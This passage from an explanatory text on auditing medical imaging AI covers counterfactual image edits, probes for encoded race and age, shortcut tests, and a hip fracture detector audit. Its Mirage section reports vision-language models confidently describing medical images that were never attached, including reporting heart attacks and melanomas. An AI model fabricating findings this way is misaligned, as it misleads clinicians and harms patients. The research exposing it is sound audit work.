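| C | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Average change | | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| Answers flipped | | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Subtracting the control leaves an average fall of about 0.29 due to the drain. The model classified films A, B and D as positive only because of the drain, so these are wrong-reason predictions. It detected the collapse in film C without the drain. Film E was borderline, and its classification flipped when the auditor erased anything, so it provides little evidence about drains.

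Five films are too few for a conclusion. The hypothetical detector in the subgroup example flagged 152 treated collapses. Suppose erasing the drain flips its prediction on 75 of them and the control edit flips it on 6, including 4 that flip under both edits. Then 71 flip only when the drain is erased and 2 flip only under the control edit, a split far too uneven to be chance. The subgroup table gave an estimate of 72 wrong-reason predictions, but that estimate, unlike the result from the edits, assumes that treated and untreated collapses are equally easy to see.

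When a score is close to 0 or 1, a small change in it can mean a large effect. For example, a fall from 0.999 to 0.990 cuts the odds from 999:1 to 99:1. Researchers therefore often measure the change in log-odds, or logit, which is ln(S / (1 − S)) for a score S.

Inserting a drain into healthy films tests whether a drain is enough to cause a false alarm. Inserting and erasing a feature can give different results. If a film has two letters and either is enough for a positive answer, erasing one doesn't change the answer, but adding one to a film without letters does. The scale-bar study of melanoma software was an insertion test.

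### Removing the disease and keeping the shortcut

An auditor may also want films that show a drain but no collapsed lung. Real films like this are scarce. They make up 1% of CANDID-PTX, a public collection of chest films, and one study's test set had only 16.

That study, by Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, produced 628 more by editing the collapse out of real films. The researchers used a diffusion model, a generative network that makes images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. They had trained it on 487,680 chest films with descriptions of the findings. An edit works as follows:

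1. Outline the collapse (the edit mask) and the drain (the keep mask).
2. Add noise to the film in steps, recording the noise so that the software can retrace its path.
3. Remove the noise again. Inside the edit mask, a text prompt for a normal film steers the result.
4. After each step, restore the area inside the keep mask from the original. Let the area outside both masks adjust freely, which avoids a visible seam.
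5. Discard edits in which the change to the image doesn't match the change in its description, as scored by a separate network.

They used the same method to remove signs of COVID-19 from Spanish films while leaving the hospitals' markers in place. The table gives the accuracy of four detectors. None of the edited films should show the disease, so every positive call on them counts as an error.

| Detector | Real test films | Edited films |
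|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, positive and negative training films from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, all training films from the Spanish source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, trained on CANDID-PTX | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, also trained to outline collapses and drains | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The detector trained on CANDID-PTX classified about 82% of the edited films as showing a collapsed lung. On the real test films, its results were almost the same as those of the detector in the last row.

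The better detector in each pair serves as a control. If the edits had left traces that resembled disease, or had failed to remove the disease, both detectors should have made many false positives. The better COVID-19 detector did equally well on real and edited films. The better collapsed-lung detector scored 12 points lower on the edited films, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to it still relying partly on drains. Edits that didn't fully erase the collapsed lung would also lower its score.

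These results are strong evidence about what the detectors use, but they don't predict accuracy in a hospital, where most patients have neither a drain nor a collapsed lung. The method also needs someone to outline the disease and the drain on every film.

### Adding one disease and watching the others

Many chest X-ray models score a dozen or more findings at once. Such a model could learn that sick patients often have several findings, and raise its pneumonia score because the film shows a lung mass. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adding a single finding to normal films.

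The editor combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from text, with a general image-editing tool, and neither needs further training. It adds a moderate amount of noise to a real X-ray and then removes it, guided by a prompt such as "right upper lobe mass". Enough of the original remains to preserve most of the patient's anatomy. The editor doesn't use masks, so it is faster than RadEdit but has less control over what changes.

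A radiologist and a radiology resident rated 800 edited films, made by adding each of eight findings to 100 normal films. They judged 745 (93%) realistic. For six of the eight findings, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the films. The rate was 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, and the researchers dropped both. The researchers acknowledge that the realism figure may be too high because the readers had no real films mixed in for comparison.

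Cooke and colleagues then ran four publicly available models on the original and edited films. They converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores, because the models use different scales. Every model raised its scores for findings that nobody had added. Ark+, a large model meant for many chest X-ray tasks, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. The scores of another large model, ELIXR-B, moved by 58 to 75 points for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs.

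Some of those increases were probably correct, because the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films for fluid in the lungs and in 35% to 50% of the films for every other prompt. The two largest models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the researchers had added. This could be a shortcut or a response to something the editor does to every film. Running normal films through the editor without adding a finding would help to separate the two, but the published comparison is with untouched originals. The increases for unrelated findings such as hernia are better evidence of shortcuts.

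The researchers also retrained a model on 65,315 real films and 136,000 synthetic ones. Its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar model trained only on real films from the same source when both were tested on films from the National Institutes of Health and from Boston. RoentGen had learned from the Boston films, so they weren't entirely new. On other outside films, the AUC was 1% to 11% higher for five of six findings.

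In the editing test, the retrained model mostly stopped raising its scores for unrelated findings. This is weaker evidence than the AUC on real films, because the model had been trained on images from the same editor. Retraining also introduced a new error. Each synthetic film had only one added finding, so the model now tended to underestimate a second finding when one was already present. Hospital patients often have both.

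### Paired skin images for dermatologists

In these tests the auditor chooses what to change. A generative model can also search for changes that alter the classifier's output, and experts then work out what it changed. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), a preprint later published in Nature Biomedical Engineering, used this method on five skin cancer classifiers. Two were smartphone apps, and the other three came from research or were modelled on research systems.

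For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to alter images. Each altered image had to look real and get a chosen score from the classifier, and the generator had to be able to turn it back into something close to the original. They made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. Comparing these with each other, rather than with the photograph, cancels out any change that the generator makes to every image.

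The researchers kept only pairs whose two images fell on opposite sides of the classifier's operating point and had no obvious flaws. That left pairs from 192 photographs for each classifier, 100 taken through a dermatoscope and 92 with an ordinary camera. Two dermatologists independently recorded how the images in each pair differed, without knowing which image was which or which classifier they were made for. They first described the differences in their own words, then chose from a list based on those descriptions. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so 960 pairs would take each dermatologist about 24 hours.

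| Difference between the paired images | Effect on the classifiers | Used by dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Usually towards malignant; the most common difference for all five | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant in some, especially the competition-style classifier | Yes |
| Pinker skin around the lesion | Towards benign in some and malignant in others | No established use |
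| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Towards benign in some and malignant in others | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | Towards malignant | No established use |

The classifiers had learned some dermatology, but they also responded to the lighting. When an attribute counts towards cancer in one classifier and against it in another, at least one of them has probably learned a coincidental pattern in its training data. The darker surrounding skin is more worrying because it could lead to more false alarms for people with dark skin, whether it reflects skin tone, shadow or camera exposure. The generated images don't show which of these it is.

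A change that is easy to see will get recorded more often than a subtle one, even if the subtle one moves the score further, so the frequency of a difference doesn't measure its effect. To check the finding about pink skin, DeGrave and colleagues therefore shifted the colour of 20,260 real images by a fixed amount. Pinker images got lower cancer scores from one classifier (by up to 0.17) and higher scores from one of the apps, as the generated pairs had suggested. This second step makes the audit much more convincing, though so far it has been done only for colour.

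Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card and required the classifier's weights. The researchers extracted the apps' weights from their Android installation files, but a hospital would have to ask the developer for them.

### How an edit can mislead

An edit may leave an artefact, such as a seam, a blur or a faint texture, that changes the score by itself. The control strip guards against this for simple edits. For generated images, the auditor can run films through the editor without changing any finding, or include a second model known not to use the shortcut, as in RadEdit.

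An edit meant to change one feature can also change others. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator with a separate control for each of seven features on a dermatologists' checklist. Turning up the pigmentation control raised an independent network's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations and its reading for blue-white veil by 7.2. A classifier that responds to this edit may be responding to the veil. The auditor should measure the other features before and after the edit, using a separate detector or a clinician who doesn't know what the edit was for. If those features also change, the auditor can't attribute the classifier's response to the intended feature alone.

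Editing can produce images unlike any real one. In the same study, about 80% of the images from one early test had an average colour outside the range of nearly all real photographs. Correcting the generator's starting noise reduced this to between 7% and 13%. Auditors can check for this problem by comparing edited images with real ones on simple measures such as colour and brightness, and by asking clinicians to pick out the edited images from a mixed set.

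*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the most informative edited image is one that stays close to the original but that the classifier assigns to the other class, and that realism matters less. It proposes a method without a generator, partly because it can be hard to tell whether a generated change reflects the classifier or what the generator has learned about how images look. The argument holds for locating a classifier's decision boundary, but an auditor assessing harm to patients needs images that a clinic could produce.

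A generator can learn the same shortcut as a classifier because both train on the same kind of hospital data. When Pérez-García and colleagues used an earlier editing method to remove a collapsed lung, it could remove the chest drain as well. A detector that relied entirely on the drain would then correctly change its answer to "healthy" and pass the test. A keep mask prevents this if the shortcut and the disease are in separate parts of the image.

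Another safeguard is to check edited images with independent classifiers. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* does this for microsatellite instability in bowel cancer. The predictions of three other classifiers shifted in the same direction as the edits, but all three were trained on tissue from the same public collection, so they might share its biases.

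Researchers can also test the whole procedure on classifiers whose workings are known. Rahman and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to detect one feature each, using pairs of images closely matched on the other six. Their editing test identified the right feature every time. An earlier attempt failed because the training images for blue-white veil differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil.

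They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which should have learned nothing about melanoma. Some of these still gave statistically significant responses to the edits, so auditors should also compare the size of a significant response with the responses of such null classifiers. The finding on pigmentation held up by that standard. More pigmentation raised the score in all 15 melanoma classifiers trained on one collection, by an average of 3.12 in log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. This increase was about four times the null response after adjusting for differences in scale.

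### Taking the image away

A vision-language model may be able to answer from the wording of the question alone. The most drastic edit is to leave the image out. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint, with general-purpose models released in 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude.

They first asked 200 questions such as what type of fracture was visible on an X-ray, without attaching anything. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised this to between 90% and 100% for most of them. Asked repeatedly to diagnose missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported disease more often than normal results, including heart attacks and melanomas. (The prompt for that experiment stated that one image was attached.)

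The researchers then gave four models the questions from six standard benchmarks, with and without the images, and calculated what they call the mirage score:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and medical benchmarks were among the most affected. After training on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed, a small language model that can't process images beat the larger models on unseen questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

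The ratio of the score without images to the score with them is somewhat inflated because it includes lucky guesses. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical knowledge test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without, a ratio of 67%. Random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 52%, so about half of GPT-5.1's advantage over guessing didn't depend on the images. That is still a serious problem for a benchmark of visual skill.

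To clean up the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
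| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The cleaned scores are too harsh to take literally. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so this rule would remove nearly half of even a perfect benchmark. It also keeps the questions whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below chance. The researchers say the cleaned scores are only for comparing the models that took part.

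For clinical products, the study shows that neither a high benchmark score nor a fluent description of the findings is evidence that a model reads images. It also points to the danger that software might write a plausible report even if an image upload fails. The models generally scored higher with images than without, so this doesn't show that they ignore images they are given. The study tested no approved medical device. The researchers used the models mainly through programming interfaces, and the companies' consumer apps more often reported that an image was missing. A classifier whose only input is an image can't use a question to guess the answer.

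A hospital considering a product that reads text as well as images can run the test itself:

1. Collect cases with known diagnoses, along with the referral notes that the product would normally receive.
2. Run each case with its own image, with no image, with a blank image, and with another patient's image of the same type but the opposite diagnosis.
3. Don't tell the model that the image is missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on most types of question when told to guess, so a warning would hide part of the problem.
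4. Count how often the product reports a missing or blank image, and how often its diagnosis follows the image when the image and the notes disagree.

A model that gives the same answer with and without an image may still have used the image. The notes may have suggested the right diagnosis and the image may have confirmed it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from a single answer whether the model used the image it was given. Swapping the image helps distinguish these cases. If the notes mention a suspected collapsed lung, the film shows two healthy lungs and the product still reports a collapse, the diagnosis came from the notes.

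## Testing whether the model uses an attribute it encodes

An auditor can erase a chest drain from an X-ray, but can't erase the patient's sex or the traces left by the scanner, because these affect the whole image. The auditor can instead examine the model's internal features. A model encodes an attribute if the attribute can be recovered from those features. It uses the attribute if its answers would change without that information. Encoding is fairly easy to measure, but models also encode information that plays no part in their diagnoses.

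### Predicting race from an X-ray

The best-known example is race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images. They treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe they can't identify a patient's race from an image. On chest X-rays, the networks' AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection used for training and 0.96 to 0.98 on other collections. It was 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

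The researchers couldn't find where in the image the information about race was. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. In most cases, networks could predict race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole film. They also did well on films filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Masking parts of a chest film is therefore unlikely to remove the information about race.

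Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a study of heart ultrasound videos, found that networks predicted age and sex well at more than one institution but predicted race much less accurately. Its experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, from other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

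Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks on race labels, so the high AUCs show that race is detectable. That is only one of the two conditions for a shortcut, so none of this proves that diagnostic models use race as one. They acknowledge that their work did not establish any new differences in performance between racial groups, yet they write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability", which goes further than their experiments.

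### How a linear probe works

To find out what a diagnostic model encodes, auditors usually train a linear probe. The last layer of a network, the prediction layer, receives a list of numbers for each image (1,024 of them in DenseNet-121). It multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the disease score. A probe is a second prediction layer for the attribute:

1. Freeze the trained model so that its weights can't change.
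2. Run the images through it and save the list of numbers h₁, h₂, … for each one.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.
4. Calculate the classifier's AUC for the attribute on patients who weren't in its training data.

A high AUC means that the attribute is available to the prediction layer, but not that the layer uses it. Consider a model with just two internal features and two possible prediction layers:

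| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Disease score, equal weights (1 and 1) | Disease score, unequal weights (1.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, diseased | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Man, diseased | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Woman, healthy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Man, healthy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A probe that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 gives +2 for every woman and −2 for every man, so it predicts sex with a perfect AUC. If the disease score weights the two features equally, it separates diseased from healthy patients regardless of sex. With unequal weights, women score higher than men with the same diagnosis, and a diseased man gets the same score as a healthy woman. The probe gives the same result for both models because it doesn't use the disease weights.

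In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem on real X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. They probed four versions of DenseNet-121 for race. Two were trained to detect disease, one was trained only on everyday photographs (ImageNet), and one had random weights.

| What the network had learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
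|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Chest films of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, yet its features predicted race as well as the disease models' features did. An AUC of 0.78 is therefore not evidence that a model learned about race while learning to detect disease. An auditor who reports a probe result should always report the result for an untrained network too, and preferably for a network trained on photographs.

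A linear probe can miss an attribute that the network encodes nonlinearly. Glocker and colleagues therefore overstate the sensitivity of linear probes when they compare the probe to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that a linear probe couldn't recover race from some models trained to match images with text, but a small neural network could. An auditor who gets a low AUC from a linear probe should try a nonlinear one before concluding that the attribute is absent.

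### Resampling the test set

Glocker and colleagues proposed three further checks and tried them on disease models trained on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They first examined the models' errors. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models wrongly cleared Black patients more often than White patients, but the groups in the test data also differed in other ways, including age. In CheXpert, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others.

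To correct for this, the researchers resampled the test set, drawing films at random with repeats allowed, so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. They kept a single operating point for all patients, chosen to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%.

| Measure | White, original | Black, original | White, resampled | Black, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
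| Films wrongly labelled "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Films wrongly labelled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusions found, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Pleural effusions found, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Resampling removed most or all of the gap between groups in how often films were wrongly labelled "no finding", which suggests that this gap mainly reflected the make-up of the test groups. The gap in sensitivity for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) didn't change. Models trained on one collection and tested on the other produced similar gaps, which also suggests that the gaps came from the test data rather than from a peculiarity of one training set.

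The gap found before resampling still matters to patients. If a hospital's Black patients are younger and the model wrongly clears more young patients, it will wrongly clear more Black patients whether or not it uses race. Resampling can also hide a shortcut, because a model that relied on age would look fair across races once their ages matched. The auditor should therefore test age separately.

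### Multitask training and inspecting the features

For the second check, the researchers trained a multitask model, a single network with separate prediction layers for disease, sex and race. If sex or race helped to predict disease, training the network to predict them too might improve its diagnoses, but the AUC for disease hardly changed. The multitask model predicted race much better than the probes on the ordinary disease model did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, so the ordinary model had encoded race less strongly than it could have.

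An unchanged AUC is weak evidence that race had no effect, because the model's errors can shift between groups without changing the AUC. On MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary model found 84% of effusions in White patients and 79% in Black patients. The multitask model found 86% and 74%, so the gap grew from 5 points to 12. Encoding race more strongly may have caused this, but comparing two models can't establish it, since retraining the same model can also change the gap.

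As a third check, the researchers plotted the principal components of the features and coloured the points by disease, sex, race and age. In the ordinary model, disease separated clearly along the first component, with no obvious pattern for sex or race. Younger patients clustered towards "no finding", as expected. In the multitask model, sex dominated the first component and disease the second, while race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. This pattern resembles that of the two-feature model with equal weights, which encodes sex but doesn't use it.

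Plots like these can miss attributes that a model encodes. The study of image-text models found no clear patterns for sensitive attributes in its plots, even though probes could recover the attributes. Glocker and colleagues therefore also ran statistical tests, which found that Black patients' scores for pleural effusion differed from those of White and Asian patients, even in the resampled data. They report no strong evidence that the models use race, but say they could have missed weak links. Biased labels could also have caused the effusion gap, since resampling wouldn't correct the labels if doctors had systematically missed effusions in one group.

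### The shortcut test of Brown and colleagues

A more direct test is to change how strongly the model encodes the attribute and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this by training many versions of the same model. For age, the test works as follows:

1. Add a second prediction layer, or head, that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the disease head.
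2. During training, multiply the age head's effect on the shared features by a number λ, so that the features change according to: gradient of the disease loss + λ × gradient of the age loss. A positive λ makes the network encode age more strongly. A negative λ makes it discard information about age.
3. Train models with 25 values of λ, each from five random starting points, for a total of 125.
4. Freeze each model and probe it for age. Record the probe's average error in years.
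5. Measure each model's AUC for the disease and its fairness gap. Exclude models whose AUC is too low to be useful (below 0.8 in this study).
6. Calculate the rank correlation between age encoding and the fairness gap over the remaining models. If the gap grows as encoding gets stronger, the model is using age as a shortcut.

The correlation is informative only if the models differ enough in how strongly they encode the attribute. On the chest films, a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the average age every time gave an error of 13.6 years. A probe of the ordinary effusion model was off by 11.9 years, so that model encoded age weakly.

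Age is continuous, so the researchers measured the fairness gap without dividing patients into age groups. They fitted one logistic regression to the model's answers for diseased patients and another to its answers for healthy patients, with age as the only predictor. The gap, which they call separation, is the average size of the two slopes:

Separation = (|slope in diseased patients| + |slope in healthy patients|) / 2

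A separation of 0.02 means the odds of a positive call change by about 22% per decade of age (e^0.2 = 1.22). The measure detects only steady trends, so a model that did badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients could still score close to zero.

To check that the test works, the researchers created two altered versions of the NIH chest films. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average three years older than those without. The researchers dropped selected patients to increase the difference to 11 years in one version and roughly remove it in the other. They also tested for race in a model that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert films, and for age in a model that recognises skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means models that encoded the attribute more strongly were less fair.

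| Task | Attribute | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age difference increased | Age | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age difference removed | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test gave the expected results on the altered data. The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that encoding alone is a poor guide to whether a model uses an attribute. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with probes off by 8.5 to 9.5 years, average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on the balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on the biased data. By this measure, the second group was 24 times as unfair.

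Acne was the example of unfairness without a detected shortcut. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the model encoded age strongly. The model's separation was 0.058 to 0.076, so the odds of it calling a case acne changed by a factor of about two per decade of age. It also missed more acne in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age didn't significantly change this gap. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people, too few examples, or poorer labels. In that case, the remedy would be better data on older patients, and removing age information from the model would do little good.

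But the correlations for acne (0.18) and for effusion in the original data (0.22) are almost the same, even though only one is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With just over 100 models in each test, the difference between them isn't meaningful. The acne result is evidence that age isn't the main cause of a very large gap, but it doesn't prove that the model makes no use of age. The researchers also caution that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure its strength.

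Weak correlations have another possible explanation, which is that forcing a network to discard age may also damage features it needs to recognise disease. A model that is worse for everyone may have smaller gaps between groups. For effusion in the original data, the fairer models did have lower AUCs. For enlarged hearts, some models were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so this explanation is much less plausible there.

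### When the attribute is a cause of the disease

Age can legitimately affect a diagnosis because it is a true risk factor for many diseases. Suppose a film has an ambiguous shadow that is three times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it. If 5% of young patients and 30% of old patients have the disease, the shadow raises the probability to 14% for a young patient and 56% for an old one. A model that calculates these probabilities correctly and has an operating point of 50% will flag the old patient and clear the young one.

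This model has a fairness gap, because it will miss more of the young patients who are ill. It also underestimates risk in a clinic where young patients come only after a specialist refers them and 30% of them have the disease. A young patient with the shadow there also has a 56% chance of being ill, but the model still gives 14%.

For this reason, Brown and colleagues count a model's use of age as shortcut learning only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide how much improvement is considerable. They chose separation as their fairness measure because it compares error rates. A measure that required the model to flag equal shares of young and old patients would make no sense for a disease of old age. They treat race differently because it is a social category with no comparable causal link to the disease, so any use of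 it is likely to be a shortcut.

Comparing the 125 models can help with this decision. If some are fairer than the original at the same AUC, as with enlarged hearts, patients gain nothing from the original model's use of the attribute. If the fairer models are less accurate, clinicians have to decide whether the trade is worthwhile. The drop in accuracy may also come from the method used to remove the attribute. For effusion, training on age-balanced data gave fairer models with an AUC of 0.883, compared with 0.882 on the original data, so it makes sense to try balancing before concluding that the model needs age.

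### What an auditor can do without retraining

The shortcut test requires the training images, the patients' attributes, the training code and enough computing power to train the model 125 times. An outside auditor rarely has any of these. The preprint *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) describes the detailed medical imaging code as proprietary, though pseudocode and the code for a simulated example are public. The practical solution is to ask the developer to run the test and provide the encoding, AUC and fairness gap for every model. The result applies to the way the developer trains the model, so the test needs repeating if the training data change.

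An auditor with access to the internal features can try a smaller intervention. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took features from large pretrained networks and erased everything that a linear classifier could use to predict sex, race or age. They trained new prediction layers on the edited features, which takes far less computation than retraining the networks. This reduced the differences between age groups in how often the models classified sick patients as healthy. Age information was therefore contributing to the gap, although the erasure leaves nonlinear traces of the attributes and may remove some signs of disease along with age.

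To test whether a finished model uses an attribute, the auditor could erase the attribute from the features, keep the model's original prediction layer and count how many predictions change. The original layer is needed because training a new one wouldn't show whether the original one used the attribute. As a control, the auditor could erase randomly chosen directions from the features instead, matching the number erased for the attribute. This would serve the same purpose as the control strip in the chest-drain test.

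### Combining detectors with ShortKit-ML

Since any one probe can miss an attribute, it is tempting to run many detectors and count how many agree. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, present a free Python package with 20 detection methods. They tested the 13 that need only a model's features, the diagnoses and the recorded attributes. These include:

- methods that analyse the features themselves, such as probes, clustering and statistical comparisons between groups;
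- fairness measures, which compare predictions between groups;
- methods that look for shortcuts in how a classifier learns from the features.

The researchers first created artificial features in which a few dimensions differed between two groups by a known amount, measured in standard deviations. Of the twelve detectors that could run on these data, five flagged a difference of 0.2, seven or eight flagged 0.5, and eight flagged 0.8 or more. The other four never flagged anything. Three of the eight flagged every dataset, including those with no difference. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated false alarms but also missed the difference of 0.2.

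On real chest films, the researchers recommend ignoring the three detectors that always raise an alarm, which leaves ten. The table gives the range across the networks they tested. The counts for ten detectors were calculated from the published results for each method.

| Films and attribute | Agreement, all 13 detectors | Agreement, 10 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert, age or race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
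| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 5–6 | 2–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age or race | 5 | 2–3 |

Even the lower counts may be too high. A fourth detector, which looks for frequency patterns, falsely flagged every artificial dataset that contained no difference when the features had 512 dimensions, and some of the real networks have features with more dimensions than that. Without this detector, for three of the four networks, clustering is the only method that detects race on MIMIC-CXR. Age and race also triggered the same detectors in every network, and the researchers attribute this to thresholds too coarse to distinguish the two.

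Linear probes usually detected sex but never race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that networks encode race in a more scattered, nonlinear form, and they warn that an audit based on linear probes alone could wrongly clear a model. The warning is sound, but their explanation remains a hypothesis because so few reliable detectors agreed on race.

The ShortKit-ML paper also states that finding an attribute in the features doesn't prove that the model relies on it or that it harms patients. ShortKit-ML is therefore most useful for deciding which attributes to test by intervening on the model. Before counting the detectors that agree, an auditor should shuffle the attribute among the patients, run the package again, and exclude any detector that still raises an alarm.

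## A complete audit worked through: a hip fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied several of these procedures to one hip fracture detector and published enough figures for readers to check their conclusions. They last searched the literature in December 2021 and found no published audit of a medical AI system. The detector is several years old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current products, but the audit is still a useful example, partly because of what it left out.

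### The detector and its data

The researchers collected the frontal pelvic X-rays that doctors at the Royal Adelaide Hospital ordered in standard care between 2005 and 2015, and split each film into a left and a right hip. They removed hips with metal implants, which left 50,363 images. They trained the detector, a convolutional network with 172 layers, on 45,786 of these, including 4,861 fractures. The other 4,577 images, all from emergency patients, became the validation set. No patient appeared in both sets.

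The validation set contained 640 fractures, and surgeons had treated 585 of them (91.4%), which is strong evidence that they were real. The researchers also used X-ray reports, later CT or MRI scans and at least six months of follow-up to label the images. The follow-up matters because some hip fractures don't show on the first X-ray and would have been labelled healthy if the researchers had used only the first report.

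According to Oakden-Rayner's thesis, the team chose the operating point, 0.62, using the development data, where it gave a sensitivity of 95%, matching the most sensitive doctor in the study. Choosing it on the test films would have tuned the detector to the same films used to evaluate it.

### Comparison with radiologists

For the reader study, the researchers drew 200 fractures and 200 healthy hips at random from the validation set. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the films on diagnostic monitors. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. They could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and both "likely" answers included a request for more imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as detecting a fracture.

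Each doctor's answers give one sensitivity and one specificity, which make a single point rather than a curve. The researchers therefore fitted a summary curve through the five points, a method borrowed from meta-analysis. Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately would have made the doctors look worse than they were.

The detector's AUC was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.988–0.999) and the radiologists' was 0.969 (0.960–0.978). Three other radiologists, who used ordinary monitors, reached 0.943, and five doctors from other specialties reached 0.902.

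At its operating point, the detector found 191 of the 200 fractures and cleared 199 of the 200 healthy hips. The best results from any doctor were equivalent to 189 and 195, so the detector found two more fractures and raised four fewer false alarms.

The lead in AUC also depends partly on how the researchers counted uncertain answers. When they counted "likely fracture" as a positive answer, the doctors' AUC rose to 0.985, and its interval (0.958–1.000) includes the detector's result. The stricter rule, which doesn't count "likely fracture" as positive, suits a detector meant to reduce extra scans, but a doctor who suspects a fracture and orders a CT scan hasn't missed the fracture.

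Half the films in the reader study showed a fracture, compared with 14% in the full validation set. On the full set, the detector's sensitivity was 94.5% and its specificity 99.1%. Among 1,000 hips with the same fracture rate, it would miss about eight of 140 fractures and raise about eight false alarms. Based on these results alone, a hospital would have good reason to want the detector.

### The shift in operating point at Stanford

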